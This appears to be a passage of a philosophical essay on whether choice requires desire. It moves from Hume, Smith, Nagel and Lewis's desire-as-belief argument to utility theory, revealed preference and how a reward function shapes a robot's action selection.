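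A calm passion can still be strong. Sinhababu (2009), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*, notes that Hume thought habit could make a passion both calm and powerful, while vividly picturing its object makes it more violent. In Hume's example from ancient Athens, Themistocles had a secret plan to burn the other Greek states' ships. He explained it only to Aristides, who told the Athenians that it was very advantageous and very unjust, and they unanimously rejected it. Hume doubts that this showed an intense love of justice, since the Athenians had heard only the general word "advantage" and might have voted differently if they had been able to picture the burning ships.

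Hume's "passion" covers much more than felt emotion and comes close to desire in the broad sense. In *Of liberty and necessity*, he lists desire as a passion alongside grief, joy, hope and fear.

But if we know a calm passion only by its effects, our evidence for the father's kindness to his children is largely the saving it is supposed to explain. Someone who thinks the father simply judged that he ought to provide for them can point to the same saving and the same absence of feeling. Aristotle's claim that self-controlled people act on a wish faces the same difficulty.

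### Smith's argument from direction of fit

Modern Humeans have mostly dropped the psychology of pleasure and pain but kept Hume's separate roles for passion and reasoning. In Davidson's account, a pro-attitude takes the role of passion and a belief takes the role of reasoning. The best-known argument that a second belief could not replace the pro-attitude comes from Michael Smith's *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (1987), and he developed it further in a 1994 book.

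Smith is writing about motivating reasons, which explain why someone acted. They don't have to justify the action, and the agent may not be aware of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* uses his example of a vain man who picks a shop because it has a mirror, without realising that this is why.

His argument rests on direction of fit, which he explains by what happens to a state when the world doesn't match it. Suppose a woman looks into a kettle and sees that it is empty. If she believed that it was full, her belief will tend to disappear. If she wanted it to be full, her desire will tend to survive and to dispose her to fill it. Bromwich (2009), in *Clearing conceptual space for cognitivist motivational internalism*, sets out the argument that Smith builds on this difference. Its steps are these:

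1. Having a motivating reason involves having a goal.
2. Having a goal is being in a state that the world must fit.
3. Being in a state that the world must fit is desiring.
4. Therefore, anyone who has a motivating reason desires something.

The woman's reason for going to the tap explains the trip only if she was aiming at something. Her aim can't just be a belief about how things are, because her belief that the kettle is empty is already accurate and gives her nothing to correct. She needs a state that persists while the kettle is empty and disposes her to fill it. This is what Smith means by a desire.

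One objection is that hopes and wishes also have this direction of fit, and they aren't quite desires. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, Smith doesn't regard this as a deep problem. He restates the theory in terms of "pro-attitudes", a term he borrows from Davidson. This answers the objection but weakens the conclusion, which is now only that someone who acts for a reason has some favourable attitude.

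Beliefs and desires don't always behave as Smith's account of direction of fit describes. People cling to beliefs in the face of the evidence, and many stop wanting a concert ticket once they see that none are left. *Changing direction on direction of fit* (2012) proposes that we understand the difference between the two states in normative terms instead. A stubborn belief then still counts as a belief because it *ought* to give way to the evidence. But Smith needs to explain which state sent the woman to the tap, and a rule about which state is at fault doesn't tell us that. *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987), a reply to Smith, concludes that his arguments don't settle the central issue in the Humeans' favour.

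Smith's conclusion also leaves out part of what Hume wanted to show. Suppose a person reasons her way to the belief that she ought to visit a sick neighbour, and this belief produces a desire to visit him. She acts on a desire, as Smith says she must, but reason produced it. Sinhababu therefore adds to his version of the Humean theory that reasoning can change our desires only if it starts from a desire. Without this claim, he says, reason looks more like the master of the passions than their slave. *Desire, Judgment, and Reason* (2007) explores the contrasting view that all motivation involves desire but desires are themselves open to rational assessment.

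### Nagel on desires that follow from the choice

In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Thomas Nagel granted that every intentional action involves a desire but argued that this helps Humeans very little. Suppose a woman goes shopping today because otherwise she will be hungry tomorrow. She has just had lunch, so she isn't going because she is hungry now. She clearly wants to avoid being hungry tomorrow, since that is why she is going to the shop.

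Nagel separates desires that simply come over us, such as thirst, from "motivated" desires, which we reach by deliberating. He thinks it is appropriate to say that the shopper wants to avoid tomorrow's hunger, but that this follows from the thought of tomorrow's hunger having moved her. The desire is a *logically* necessary condition of her acting for that reason, but it need not be one of the causes of her action. Similarly, a runner who wins a race must have a victory, but her victory doesn't explain why she won.

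Pigden recounts in *A Niggle at Nagel* how several philosophers built on this passage. Philippa Foot used the shopping example and said that "desire" here indicates only a direction of motivation. John McDowell called the desire "consequential" on our taking the person to have acted for a certain reason. Jonathan Dancy went further and held that desires never play any causal role.

Pigden thinks they were all misled by a bad argument. A statement that follows logically from another may still describe a cause of what the other reports. If a man has sunburn, it follows that he has been in the sun, yet the sun caused the burn. In the same way, "she shopped in order to avoid hunger" may imply "she wanted to avoid hunger" because wanting a result is one of the causes of acting in order to achieve it. So Nagel has shown at most that the action *could* imply a desire that did not help cause it.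 Pigden adds that McDowell and Dancy offer little other support for the claim that beliefs can motivate action without desires.

Pigden is right about the logic, but his objection applies to Humeans too. They can't infer from the shopper's purpose that she must have wanted to avoid hunger, and then claim to have discovered a cause. Smith's argument doesn't help them either, because Nagel can agree that anyone with a goal is in a state of desiring and still ask what put her in that state. To find out whether a desire contributed anything, we need cases in which the belief or the motivation occurs without the other.

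### Beliefs that move us, and depression

If McDowell is right that judgements about what is good can move us by themselves, a person who sees that a friend is in trouble doesn't also need a desire to help. Pigden imagines a rational mantis from Mars with a taste for human brains. If beliefs need desires to motivate action, the mantis might know that it is wrong to eat his brain and not care. If moral beliefs can motivate her by themselves, this knowledge could stop her, and if it doesn't, there is something wrong with her rationality. Pigden objects that one can secure this result far too easily, by building a concern for morality into the definition of "rational".

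Smith argues that a belief of this kind would be incoherent because it would have both directions of fit, so it would tend both to disappear and to persist when the world failed to match it. Bromwich replies that the two directions can concern different things. Someone who believes that adultery is wrong would give up the belief if she found a decisive reason to think it false. The belief also disposes her to be faithful, not to *make* adultery wrong. One state can do both without contradiction, so this seems to me a complete answer to Smith's charge.

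Bromwich then argues that *all* beliefs can move us. She imagines Margot, who supposedly believes that flatback turtles are endangered. When a colleague asks whether she knew this, Margot shakes her head, and she isn't surprised to read later that the turtles are safe. It is hard to see how she believes it at all. Bromwich concludes that believing something includes being disposed to act as if it were true. A Humean can accept this and still ask what counts as acting as if it were true. A householder and an arsonist may both believe that the curtains are on fire, but only the householder runs for water, so their shared belief doesn't determine what either of them does.

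That reply works less well for beliefs about what one ought to do, which already seem to favour a particular action. Here Humeans appeal to depression and listlessness. Smith, following the philosopher Michael Stocker, says it is well known that depression can remove a person's motivation while leaving her values intact. She may still believe that she ought to ring her mother but feel no inclination to do so. If the belief were enough to motivate her, she would feel at least some inclination.

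Bromwich objects that Smith asserts this without arguing for it. Depressed people say they still hold the belief, but many studies find that depression also impairs thinking, and that depressed people see themselves, their surroundings and their future too negatively. The belief may therefore have changed along with the motivation. This is a fair challenge, but someone can think too badly of themselves and still believe they ought to ring their mother. People who feel guilty about not ringing presumably still believe it.

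Even if the belief survives depression, the case proves less than Smith wants. A belief might move people unless something blocks it, just as a glass is fragile even if it survives a fall onto foam. Bromwich rejects this weaker view because it loosens the tie between moral belief and motivation, but that objection doesn't help a Humean. On the weaker view, depression would show that a belief doesn't always suffice, but not that what is missing is a desire. Patients who lose motivation after a brain injury can provide better evidence, because researchers can test what they still believe and enjoy.

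Motivation can also outlast the belief that one has a reason to act. Shaw (2021), in *Desire and What It's Rational to Do*, describes Tom, who wants a dry-looking cake only for its chocolate coating. A scientist then alters him so that chocolate will cause him pain and no pleasure. Tom believes the scientist and now thinks that the coating counts against eating the cake, but he still feels drawn to it. This is evidence against Alex Gregory's view that desiring to do something is the same as believing one has a reason to do it, but it doesn't show that beliefs about reasons never motivate anyone.

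### From wanting a drink to inserting a coin

If desire explains any choices, it should explain why people choose the means to what they want. Finlay, in *Motivation to the Means*, considers a thirsty man who puts coins into a vending machine. Nagel found even this puzzling, because thirst may move someone to drink, but it is unclear how it moves him to put a coin in a slot.

Humeans might answer that people are built so that wanting an end and believing that something is a means to it together motivate them to take the means. Nagel and the philosopher Christine Korsgaard reply that a creature could be built differently. It might want soda and know that inserting a coin would produce some, yet feel no inclination to insert one, or it might feel drawn to whatever would prevent it from getting any. We would call such a creature irrational. So, they argue, a normal person who takes the means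 is responding to a requirement of reason, and even when he pursues what he wants, his motivation comes partly from something other than desire.

Finlay replies that wanting something already includes motivation towards the means. Suppose a parent wants her children to be happy. Their happiness isn't an action she could perform, so her desire must be a motivation to help bring it about, and a means is whatever she believes would do that. The thirsty man therefore needs no extra motivation from reason to insert the coin, since he does so as part of getting a drink.

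People don't act on everything they want. Finlay's man may keep his coins because they are commemorative quarters he prizes. Jason, another of Finlay's characters, is in love with his brother's wife but never acts on it. Finlay holds that the motivation lies in mental activity, such as looking for ways to satisfy the desire, or briefly counting separation from her as a reason to refuse a job abroad.

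The account removes Nagel's puzzle, but partly by defining desire so that the puzzle can't arise. Suppose a listless man says he wants a soda, knows how the machine works and has nothing better to do with his coins, yet makes no move towards getting one, even in thought. Finlay must say that he doesn't currently want one. That is a reasonable way to use the word, but it doesn't explain what has gone wrong with the man. The argument also addresses only whether a desire is *enough* to explain the choice of a means. Finlay finds it highly plausible that every choice needs a desire, but doesn't defend that claim in the paper.

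### Trivial or doubtful

Much of this dispute depends on how much the word "desire" covers. In the broad sense, as Shaw notes, it arguably covers even beliefs about what is good. McDowell's helpful friend then has a desire as soon as her belief moves her, without needing any further mental state. In this sense, the claim that choice needs desire is so close to trivial that Nagel, McDowell and Smith could all accept it.

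If "desire" means a felt want, the claim is strong and looks false. The father saves for the school fees without emotion, and people go to the dentist even when every feeling they notice is against going. Hume meant his calm passions to cover such cases, but each unfelt passion he admits moves the claim back towards the broad sense of "desire". Sinhababu reports that critics including G. F. Schueler, Stephen Darwall and T. M. Scanlon accuse Humeans of exploiting this ambiguity by using the plausibility of the weak claim to support the strong one.

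Finlay agrees that explaining an action by saying the agent had *a* desire is trivial, but replies that saying which desire is informative. Davidson's rich aunt, for example, would care whether her nephew came out of fondness or for the inheritance. This defends everyday explanations against the charge of triviality, but not the general claim that every choice needs some desire.

Sinhababu tries to find a sense of "desire" between the two extremes. On his account, a desire motivates action, but it also directs attention to things associated with its object and causes pleasure when the object seems more likely and displeasure when it seems less likely. Vivid images strengthen it. Aversions produce anxiety and relief, while positive desires produce disappointment and delight. So if the shopper wants to avoid hunger tomorrow, she should feel uneasy when she finds the shop shut, and picturing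 an empty fridge should make her walk faster. We wouldn't expect all of this from a belief about tomorrow alone. Because these predictions could turn out to be false, this version of the Humean theory improves on inferring the desire from the shopping trip.

This limits the theory to human beings. Sinhababu says he doesn't regard it as a necessary truth, and that agents with a different psychology may be possible. Even if he is right about people, it doesn't follow that the delivery robot needs anything that produces anxiety or relief before it can choose a corridor.

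Philosophical argument can establish that acting for a reason involves having a goal, since we would not otherwise understand what the reason explained. It can also show that a belief could move someone by itself without contradiction, so choice does not require a separate desire by definition. But it can't settle whether the shopper's concern for tomorrow and her belief about tomorrow are two states or one, or which of them made her go out, because the answers depend on how a particular kind of agent works.

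## What a utility function says and does not say about motivation

Decision theorists use numbers to describe a rational agent, which philosophers who argue about belief and desire rarely do. They assign the agent a probability for each thing that might happen and a utility for each outcome. Utility looks like a precise version of desire, but whether decision theory proves that every rational chooser has desires depends on where the numbers come from.

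### Four axioms and a theorem

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive utilities from preferences. Their theorem starts with an agent that ranks outcomes and also ranks gambles over outcomes. "A ≽ B" means that the agent ranks A at least as high as B, and "A ~ B" means that it is indifferent between them. The expression pA + (1 − p)B stands for a gamble that yields A with probability p and B otherwise. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, state the axioms as follows:

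1. Completeness: for any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both.
2. Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
3. Independence: for any A, B and C, and any p strictly between 0 and 1, A ≽ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C.
4. Continuity: if A ≽ B ≽ C, then there is some p for which pA + (1 − p)C ~ B.

Completeness requires that, for any two options, you either prefer one or are indifferent between them. Someone who is equally happy with an apple or a banana satisfies it, but someone who can't compare justice with mercy does not. Transitivity rules out cycles, such as preferring an apple to a banana, a banana to chocolate, and chocolate to an apple. Independence means that if you prefer an apple to a banana, you should also prefer a coin flip that gives an apple on heads to one that gives a banana on heads, provided the coins are equally weighted and both give chocolate on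 tails. Continuity rules out treating any outcome as so bad that no chance of it, however small, is worth taking for something better.

The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u with two properties. First, A ≽ B exactly when u(A) ≥ u(B). Second, the utility of a gamble is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

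A representation theorem assumes that an agent has a preference ranking and proves that numbers can represent it. It does not establish where the ranking came from, or whether the agent contains or consults any such numbers. The higher utility of tea therefore can't explain why someone prefers it, because we assign tea the higher utility on the basis of her preference.

### What the numbers measure

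The economist watching the delivery robot writes a utility function for it in her notebook. She is interested in three outcomes: the parcel arrives on time (A), late (B) or broken (C). The robot ranks them in that order. She can pick any two numbers for the best and worst outcomes, as long as the best gets the higher one, so she sets u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0.

To find u(B), she looks for a gamble between A and C that the robot ranks equally with a parcel that is certain to be late. Suppose the robot is indifferent when the gamble offers a 0.7 chance of A and a 0.3 chance of C. Then u(B) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

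A colleague prefers larger numbers and replaces u with 10u + 5. On his scale, A gets 15, B gets 12 and C gets 5. The gamble is now worth 0.7 × 15 + 0.3 × 5 = 12, the same as B, so he predicts the same choices as she does. Any function of the form au + b, where a > 0, would work equally well. The theorem also shows that these are the only changes that preserve both properties of u.

This makes it hard to read utility as strength of desire. On the first scale the utility of A is about 1.43 times that of B, and on the second it is 1.25 times. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, report that most economists would not consider it meaningful to say that an agent's utility in one situation is twice its utility in another. The zero is arbitrary too. One economist gives a broken parcel 0, the other gives it 5, and a third could give it −100. We therefore can't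 tell from the numbers whether the robot is averse to breaking parcels or merely wants broken ones less than late ones. We also can't tell which of two agents cares more, because a frantic nurse and a bored one who accept the same gambles get the same utility function.

Comparisons between *differences* do survive a change of scale. The step from late to on time is always three-sevenths of the step from broken to late. But this figure comes from choices between gambles, so it may reflect the robot's attitude to gambling as well as how much it cares about punctuality compared with breakage. Suppose two nurses mind lateness equally, but one of them hates taking risks. She won't give up a certain late delivery unless the chance of an on-time one reaches 0.9, so the economist assigns late delivery a utility of 0.9 and concludes that lateness hardly bothers her. Counting the anxiety of gambling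 as part of the outcome may be the right fix, but the economist would then need to know something about the nurse besides what she chooses.

### Do preferences cause choices?

Many economists have defined preferences in terms of behaviour. On this view, called revealed preference theory, saying that the robot prefers a late parcel to a broken one only means that it picks the late parcel when it could have either. Its utility function is then a compact record of its choices. The function doesn't cause those choices, just as a town's average rainfall doesn't cause rain. So if this view is right, utility doesn't cause anyone to act, and it can't be a desire if desires cause actions.

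Dietrich and List call this view behaviourism. They defend the rival view, mentalism, which holds that preferences and utilities correspond to real states of the agent. Their main opponents are the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, who argued for a "mindless economics" in 2008. Gul and Pesendorfer hold that choices are the only proper evidence in economics, and that two theories that predict the same choices are the same theory.

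Dietrich and List answer that a theory can be about more than the evidence for it. Archaeologists dig up pots, but their theories concern the people who used the pots. An economist could likewise use only evidence about choices and still draw conclusions about the minds of the people choosing. The phrase "revealed preference" suggests this, because a choice that reveals a preference must be evidence of something other than the choice.

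The economist Amartya Sen imagined a dinner guest who would take the largest apple at home. At a party, he takes the medium-sized apple when all three are available, but the smallest when the largest is missing. No ranking of the apples fits both choices. He may be following a rule of politeness, or he may want his host to think well of him. Both explanations fit what he does at the table, but his honest answer about why he did it would depend on which is true, and so might his behaviour after the host left the room. So there seems to be a fact about why he took the smaller apple that his choices at the table don't settle.

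Their positive argument for mentalism is that scientists normally accept the existence of whatever their best theories require. Physicists believe in electrons for this reason. Our best theories of economic choice require preferences and beliefs, so we should provisionally accept that they exist too.

This argument is fairly persuasive about people, whose preferences also fit with what they say and feel, but much less so in general. We can predict the path of a ray of light by assuming that it takes the quickest route, but nobody infers that the ray prefers that route. Dietrich and List identify preferences by their role in motivating action. Accurate predictions don't by themselves show that anything inside the agent plays that role.

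Hausman (2023), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, gives more specific reasons for rejecting behaviourism. He borrows an example in which Tony and Vincent both go to Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent likes it best, but Tony would rather eat at Pizza Vesuvio, which he wrongly believes is closed. They make the same choice despite having opposite preferences, so one can't infer a preference from a choice without knowing what the person believes. The philosopher Johanna Thoma, who defends a version of revealed preference theory, replies that we should describe Tony as choosing from a shorter menu of only the places he thinks are open. Hausman answers that nobody could then tell from the men's behaviour which options they had chosen. That seems a serious problem, given that behaviourism was appealing because choices are easy to observe.

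Voting is another difficulty for the view that preferences are nothing more than choices. People vote as they do because they prefer one candidate to win, but no individual voter chooses the winner. On that view, voters would have no preferences about who wins, and we couldn't explain their votes.

Hausman takes a preference to be a ranking of alternatives, as the agent understands them, based on everything the agent finds relevant. These rankings, together with beliefs, cause choices. An agent that maximises utility chooses the alternative it ranks highest among those it thinks are available. He insists that utility isn't a further good that people pursue. Erik Angner objects in *What Preferences Really Are* (2018) that preferences in economics don't need an explicit definition like Hausman's.

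Hausman's definition makes preferences real causes, but it is very broad. Moral commitments, whims and cravings all count if they affect the ranking. So the claim that every choice depends on a preference adds little to the claim that every choice depends on a desire in the broad sense. In response to the philosopher Francesco Guala, Hausman concedes that we may attribute preferences to committees, animals and robots if we understand preferences as dispositions that depend on beliefs. He adds that such preferences would have a different causal basis from ours, and that his account covers only human beings.

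### How a stone maximises utility

People sometimes argue that a system must have goals because its behaviour maximises some utility function. A simple construction shows that this doesn't follow.

Let a history be a sequence of observations and actions of some fixed length. Take any policy at all that picks one action at each point, and call it π. Now define a utility function over histories:

- u(h) = 1 if every action in h is the one that π picks at that point;
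- u(h) = 0 otherwise.

An agent that follows π always produces a history worth 1, so its expected utility is 1. No policy can do better, because no history is worth more. A policy with any chance of departing from π does worse. So π maximises expected utility, and this proof works for any choice of π.

Even a stone can be described as maximising expected utility. Suppose its options are lying still, rolling uphill and rolling downhill, and its policy is to lie still unless something pushes it, in which case it rolls downhill. If we assign a utility of 1 to every history in which the stone follows this policy and 0 to all others, the stone maximises expected utility. Unlike a function that assigns 0 to everything, this one ranks what the stone does above anything else it could do.

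Everything maximises some utility function, so doing so isn't evidence of desire. We also had to know π before we could write down u, so u can't explain why the stone follows π. This isn't a problem for von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which starts with an agent that ranks outcomes and gambles, because the stone has no ranking except the one we supplied.

The claim regains some content if we limit what utility can depend on. Suppose the robot's utility may depend only on when the parcel arrives and in what condition. A single function then has to account for the right turn at the junction, the detour when someone blocks the corridor and the slow approach to the stairs. Many behaviours we can imagine would not fit any such function. Designers impose a similar limit in reinforcement learning when they require each reward to depend only on the latest observation and action. Bowling and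 colleagues prove that the four axioms don't guarantee that such rewards can express an agent's preferences, but that adding a fifth axiom does.

We also need to hold the function fixed from one situation to the next. If it can change whenever the behaviour changes, no behaviour could count against it. Kogelmann likewise requires that any account of what rational agents prefer make it possible to violate the axioms, because otherwise the theory is useless for many purposes.

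But a limit can also be too strict. If the dinner guest's options are just three apples, his choices are inconsistent. If one of his options is "the medium apple when a larger one was on the plate", they are consistent, which seems the right verdict on a polite man. But if we allow every such refinement, we can again assign the stone a utility function. Hausman recommends refining the options only as far as the case requires. For example, to predict whether someone will drink coffee or tea, we may need to distinguish ordinary mornings from mornings before an important meeting. This is sensible, but it means that we have to judge what the agent might care about before we can learn anything from the mathematics.

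We can also require that something inside the agent represents how valuable the outcomes are, and that the agent's choices would change if that representation changed. The stone fails this test, but the robot passes it, at least for the two numbers it compares at the junction. If an engineer changes the left corridor's 6 to a 9, the robot turns left.

### How utility differs from desire

Even when a utility function describes something real inside an agent, it is a different kind of thing from an ordinary desire.

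| | A desire | A utility function |
|---|---|---|
| Object | One thing, roughly described, such as a cup of tea | Every outcome in the ranking and every gamble over them |
| Strength | Strong or weak, even when nothing else is on offer | No natural zero or unit; only ratios of differences have meaning |
| Conflict | Desires can pull in opposite directions, and the losing one may persist | The ranking has already settled any conflict |
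| Satiation | Fades once the person has had enough | Stays the same; the outcomes include how much she has had |
| Felt quality | Often comes with an urge, or with pleasure at the prospect | None |
| Comparison | Can concern one thing alone | Always sets one thing against another |
| Completeness | People have no desires at all about most things | Covers every pair of outcomes |
| Causal role | Helps to cause action, on the standard theory | A cause for mentalists, a summary for behaviourists |

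A utility function leaves out conflict between desires and how those desires feel. Suppose a nurse at the end of a long shift wants both to go home and to finish her round. She stays, but keeps looking at the clock. Her utility function shows that she ranks staying above leaving, but not that she still wants to leave. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who desires tea tends to act, feel and think in certain ways, and will typically feel an urge to get some if she doesn't have any. Of these tendencies, a utility function represents only the tendency to act.

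Satiation shows how much detail a theorist has to include when describing outcomes. A woman who wants tea at four o'clock may want none at five, after three cups. We would ordinarily say that her desire has gone, but a decision theorist can say that her preferences never changed, because she always ranked stopping after three cups above having a fourth. In a similar example from Hausman, whether Jack prefers two scoops of ice cream to one depends on whether he has just eaten a large dinner, is on a diet or is likely to drip ice cream on his suit. For his preferences to satisfy the axioms, Jack would have to rank complete states of the world. Hausman regards this as an idealisation, since a complete and consistent ranking would be "a remarkable intellectual achievement" and nobody has one.

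The row on comparison raises a question that Schulz (2015) discusses in *Preferences vs. Desires*: whether the states that move us are fundamentally like desires, each directed at one thing, or like preferences, each comparing two. This is hard to settle because we can explain either in terms of the other. If a woman has a strong desire for tea and a weak one for coffee, we can derive her preference for tea. But if we start with preferences, we can say that she desires tea because she prefers having it to going without. Schulz argues that we can't settle the question by appealing to the structure of rational choice theory or to computational efficiency. He leans towards preferences because they make it easier to explain certain observed patterns in people's decisions.

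If he is right, people may choose without fundamentally having desires in this one-at-a-time sense. They would still have motivational states, so this would pose little threat to Hume's view.

Decision theory requires a ranking, but that ranking might come from beliefs about which outcomes are good rather than from separate desires. David Lewis tried to use decision theory to rule out one version of this idea.

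### Lewis on desire as belief

In papers published in 1988 and 1996, Lewis argued that a view he called Desire as Belief leads to contradiction. On this view, a rational agent desires a thing exactly as much as she believes it to be good. If this were true, a number measuring her desire would also measure her belief, and her desires would not vary independently of her beliefs in the way Hume supposed.

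*Desire Beyond Belief* (Hájek and Pettit 2004) explains the decision theory behind the argument. C(X) is the agent's degree of belief in X, from 0 to 1. V(A), the desirability of A, is the average value of the ways A might come true, weighted by how likely each is *given* A. For each proposition A there is a proposition Å, read as "A is good". The thesis is that V(A) = C(Å), whatever evidence the agent gets.

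Suppose a hospital manager is wondering whether the board will buy a fleet of robots. Buying them would be good if they are sound and not good if they are faulty. She gives each of the four possibilities (bought or not, sound or faulty) a probability of 1/4. She is therefore 1/2 sure that buying would be good, so according to the thesis her desire for the purchase should be 1/2. Then someone she trusts tells her that the price is too high for the board unless the robots turn out to be faulty. This rules out the board buying sound robots, and the other three possibilities now get 1/3 each. She is now 1/3 sure that the robots are sound, so according to the thesis her desire should be 1/3. But she knows that any robots the board buys will be faulty. If goodness counts as 1 and its absence as 0, the desirability of the purchase is 0.

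Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, restate the general argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. V(A) = C(Å), both before and after the agent learns something.
2. Learning that A is true doesn't change how desirable A is.
3. Once the agent has learned A, her belief in Å is C(Å|A), which is the probability of Å given A.
4. Therefore C(Å|A) = C(Å), so A and Å must be probabilistically independent.
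5. Except in trivial cases, the agent could learn something that destroys this independence, as the manager did.

The natural response is to give up the first step and keep the idea behind it. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, proposes that a rational person desires things to the extent of their *expected goodness*, which is consistent with decision theory. The manager's desire is then 0, as it should be. This seems to give most opponents of Hume all they need, because her desires still match her beliefs about what is good. But Broome thinks Humeans should accept the proposal too, so it doesn't help decide between the two sides.

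Bradley and List defend a restricted version of the thesis. They distinguish factual matters, such as whether the robots are sound, from evaluative ones, such as whether it would be good to own sound robots at that price. If an agent treats facts and values as independent, and we apply the thesis only to outcomes whose facts we have fully described, no factual news can produce the contradiction. If she thinks they are correlated, Bradley and List see no reason to accept the second step. For example, a decathlete who jumps well and sprints badly might hope that the best way of measuring athletic ability favours jumpers, but if she learned that she was going to sprint well, she might hope for the opposite.

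In *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, Stefánsson and Bradley (2016) go further and argue that the second step is inconsistent with the standard form of the decision theory Lewis used. But they also show, without that step, that every version of the thesis with only two levels of goodness is false. In *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, Campbell likewise claims that Lewis needs an assumption that his own principles imply is false.

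Hájek and Pettit question whether Å has to stay the same. According to some ethical theories, what is good depends partly on the judging person's state of mind. Å might then change as her beliefs change, and the equality could hold throughout. Lewis anticipated this reply and thought it too easy, since there will nearly always be *some* proposition whose probability matches a given desire, and nothing makes it the proposition that A is objectively good. His objection has force against defenders of objective value, but someone with an independent reason to think that goodness is relative to the person judging can still use Hájek and Pettit's reply.

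Another reply switches to causal decision theory, which evaluates an act by what it would bring about. Buying the robots would be evidence that they are faulty but wouldn't make them faulty, so the theory gives the purchase a value of 1/3, as the thesis requires. Alex Byrne and Alan Hájek argued in 1997 that Lewis's objections fail if we understand desire causally. Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, replies that the objections still apply on some formulations of causal decision theory, and that the formulation that avoids them has other problems.

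The thesis also has the problem of scale. It equates desirabilities with probabilities, which run from 0 to 1, so desirabilities have to as well. Hájek and Pettit acknowledge that other, equally correct scales for the same agent would break the equality. But Lewis's argument also works against the weaker claim that desire is *proportional* to belief in goodness, so the dispute is not only about scales.

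If Lewis is right, a rational agent's desires can't always equal her degrees of belief in what is good, which counts against identifying the two. But it doesn't follow that a judgement never produces a desire, or that a person who visits a sick neighbour because she thinks she ought to must have had an earlier desire.

### Economic and Aristotelian agents

Sparks and Wright (2023), in *Human-Centered AI*, contrast the economic picture of a rational agent with one they derive from Aristotle. They ask which picture of human beings we should give a machine meant to learn people's aims and help achieve them. In the economic picture, a rational person has stable and coherent preferences and takes the means to her ends, whatever those ends are. In the Aristotelian picture, she must also have good ends and well-ordered feelings.

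Ebenezer is one of several characters used to test the pictures. He works tirelessly for money and neglects everything else, but his preferences are perfectly consistent, so there is nothing wrong with him according to the economic picture. According to the Aristotelian picture, he has the wrong end, because what is worth having is the right amount of money, used well, as part of a good life.

Sherlock keeps taking a drug against his own better judgement. An economist has to work out whether he really prefers taking it or quitting, but his actions and his words conflict. For an Aristotelian, Sherlock's aim is clearly to quit. We learn this from his deliberation rather than his behaviour, because his weakness lies in failing to act on it. The economist could add that Sherlock also has a preference about his preferences, since he would rather not want the drug. But Sparks and Wright point out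 that, on the economic account, the only thing wrong is the inconsistency, which Sherlock could remove just as well by learning to want his addiction.

Carnegie gives large sums to charity because he thinks he should, but he hates doing it. He might have the same utility function as someone who gives cheerfully. Aristotle would say that the two differ in character and that Carnegie isn't yet fully rational.

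The Aristotelian picture has drawbacks. A machine that corrected Ebenezer's ends would be paternalistic, and reasonable people disagree about what a good life is. Working out what is good for someone is also harder than observing what he picks, and nobody has yet put the picture into a mathematical form that a machine could use. Sparks and Wright acknowledge all this and don't claim that their picture is better overall, only that the economic one risks leaving out important parts of human agency.

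Sparks and Wright's last character, Emma, is the most relevant to whether coherent preferences are enough for choice. She thinks of herself as a good person but rarely reflects on what that means. She gives money to a stranger one day because his plight moves her, and walks past a similar stranger the next. In the economic picture, her only fault is that she is erratic. If she happened to behave consistently, a utility function would describe her as well as it describes anyone. Sparks and Wright hold that in the Aristotelian picture she would still fall short, even if she always acted as a virtuous person would, because she never considers her reasons.

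## How a fixed reward function produces action

A training program uses the numbers from a reward function to change how an agent selects actions, and the agent can learn from reward in this way without seeking it. A utility function is different, because an economist can write one down for an agent without affecting what the agent does.

### From rewards to values

Suppose the hospital robot now fetches supplies. From the junction, a crate of blood is two steps down the left corridor, and a box of medicines is one step down the right. The reward function gives 10 points for fetching blood, 6 for medicines, 5 for a bag of laundry and nothing for an empty stretch of corridor. A trip ends as soon as the robot picks something up.

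At each step the robot is in some state s, which is its situation as the program represents it. It selects an action a, receives a reward and enters a new state. Four formulas connect the rewards to the robot's turn:

- The reward function r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s.
- The discounted return G = γR₁ + γ²R₂ + γ³R₃ + … adds up the rewards to come. R₁ is the next reward, and the discount γ is a number from 0 to 1 that makes later rewards count for less.
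- The policy π(a|s) is the probability of selecting a in s.
- The value of a state is v(s) = E[G | s], where E stands for the expected average, and the value of an action is q(s, a) = E[G | s, a]. Both assume that the agent follows its policy from then on.

With a discount of 0.9, turning left has a value of 0.9 × 0 + 0.9² × 10 = 8.1, and turning right has a value of 0.9 × 6 = 5.4. If the robot's policy is to take the action with the higher value, it goes left. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, doesn't discount the next reward, so its formula would give 9 and 6. The robot would still go left, because this change divides every value by 0.9 and leaves their order the same.

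The program can calculate 8.1 one step at a time. Halfway down the left corridor the blood is one step away, so that position has a value of 0.9 × 10 = 9. The junction is one unrewarded step further back, so turning left there has a value of 0.9 × (0 + 9) = 8.1. In general, q(s, a) = γ(r(s, a) + v(s′)), where s′ is the next state, and if several next states are possible we take the average. This is a form of the Bellman equation.

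Which way the robot turns depends on the discount as well as the reward function. With a discount of 0.5, left is worth 2.5 and right is worth 3, so the robot goes right, even though blood earns more points than medicines. A reward function can also leave out something the designers care about. In an exercise in the textbook chapter, a robot gets 1 point for escaping from a maze and 0 at all other times, with no discount. It doesn't improve, probably because it gets the same return whether it escapes in a minute or an hour. Deducting a point for every step would make faster escapes earn a higher return.

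Adding the same amount to every utility never changes which option is best, but adding the same amount to every reward can. Suppose the designers subtract 5 from the reward at every step. Left is now worth 0.9 × (−5) + 0.81 × 5 = −0.45, while right is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so the robot turns right, because the longer trip incurs the deduction twice. In a task that never ends, the subtraction would not change the robot's choice, because every course of action would incur the deduction forever.

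### What belongs to the agent

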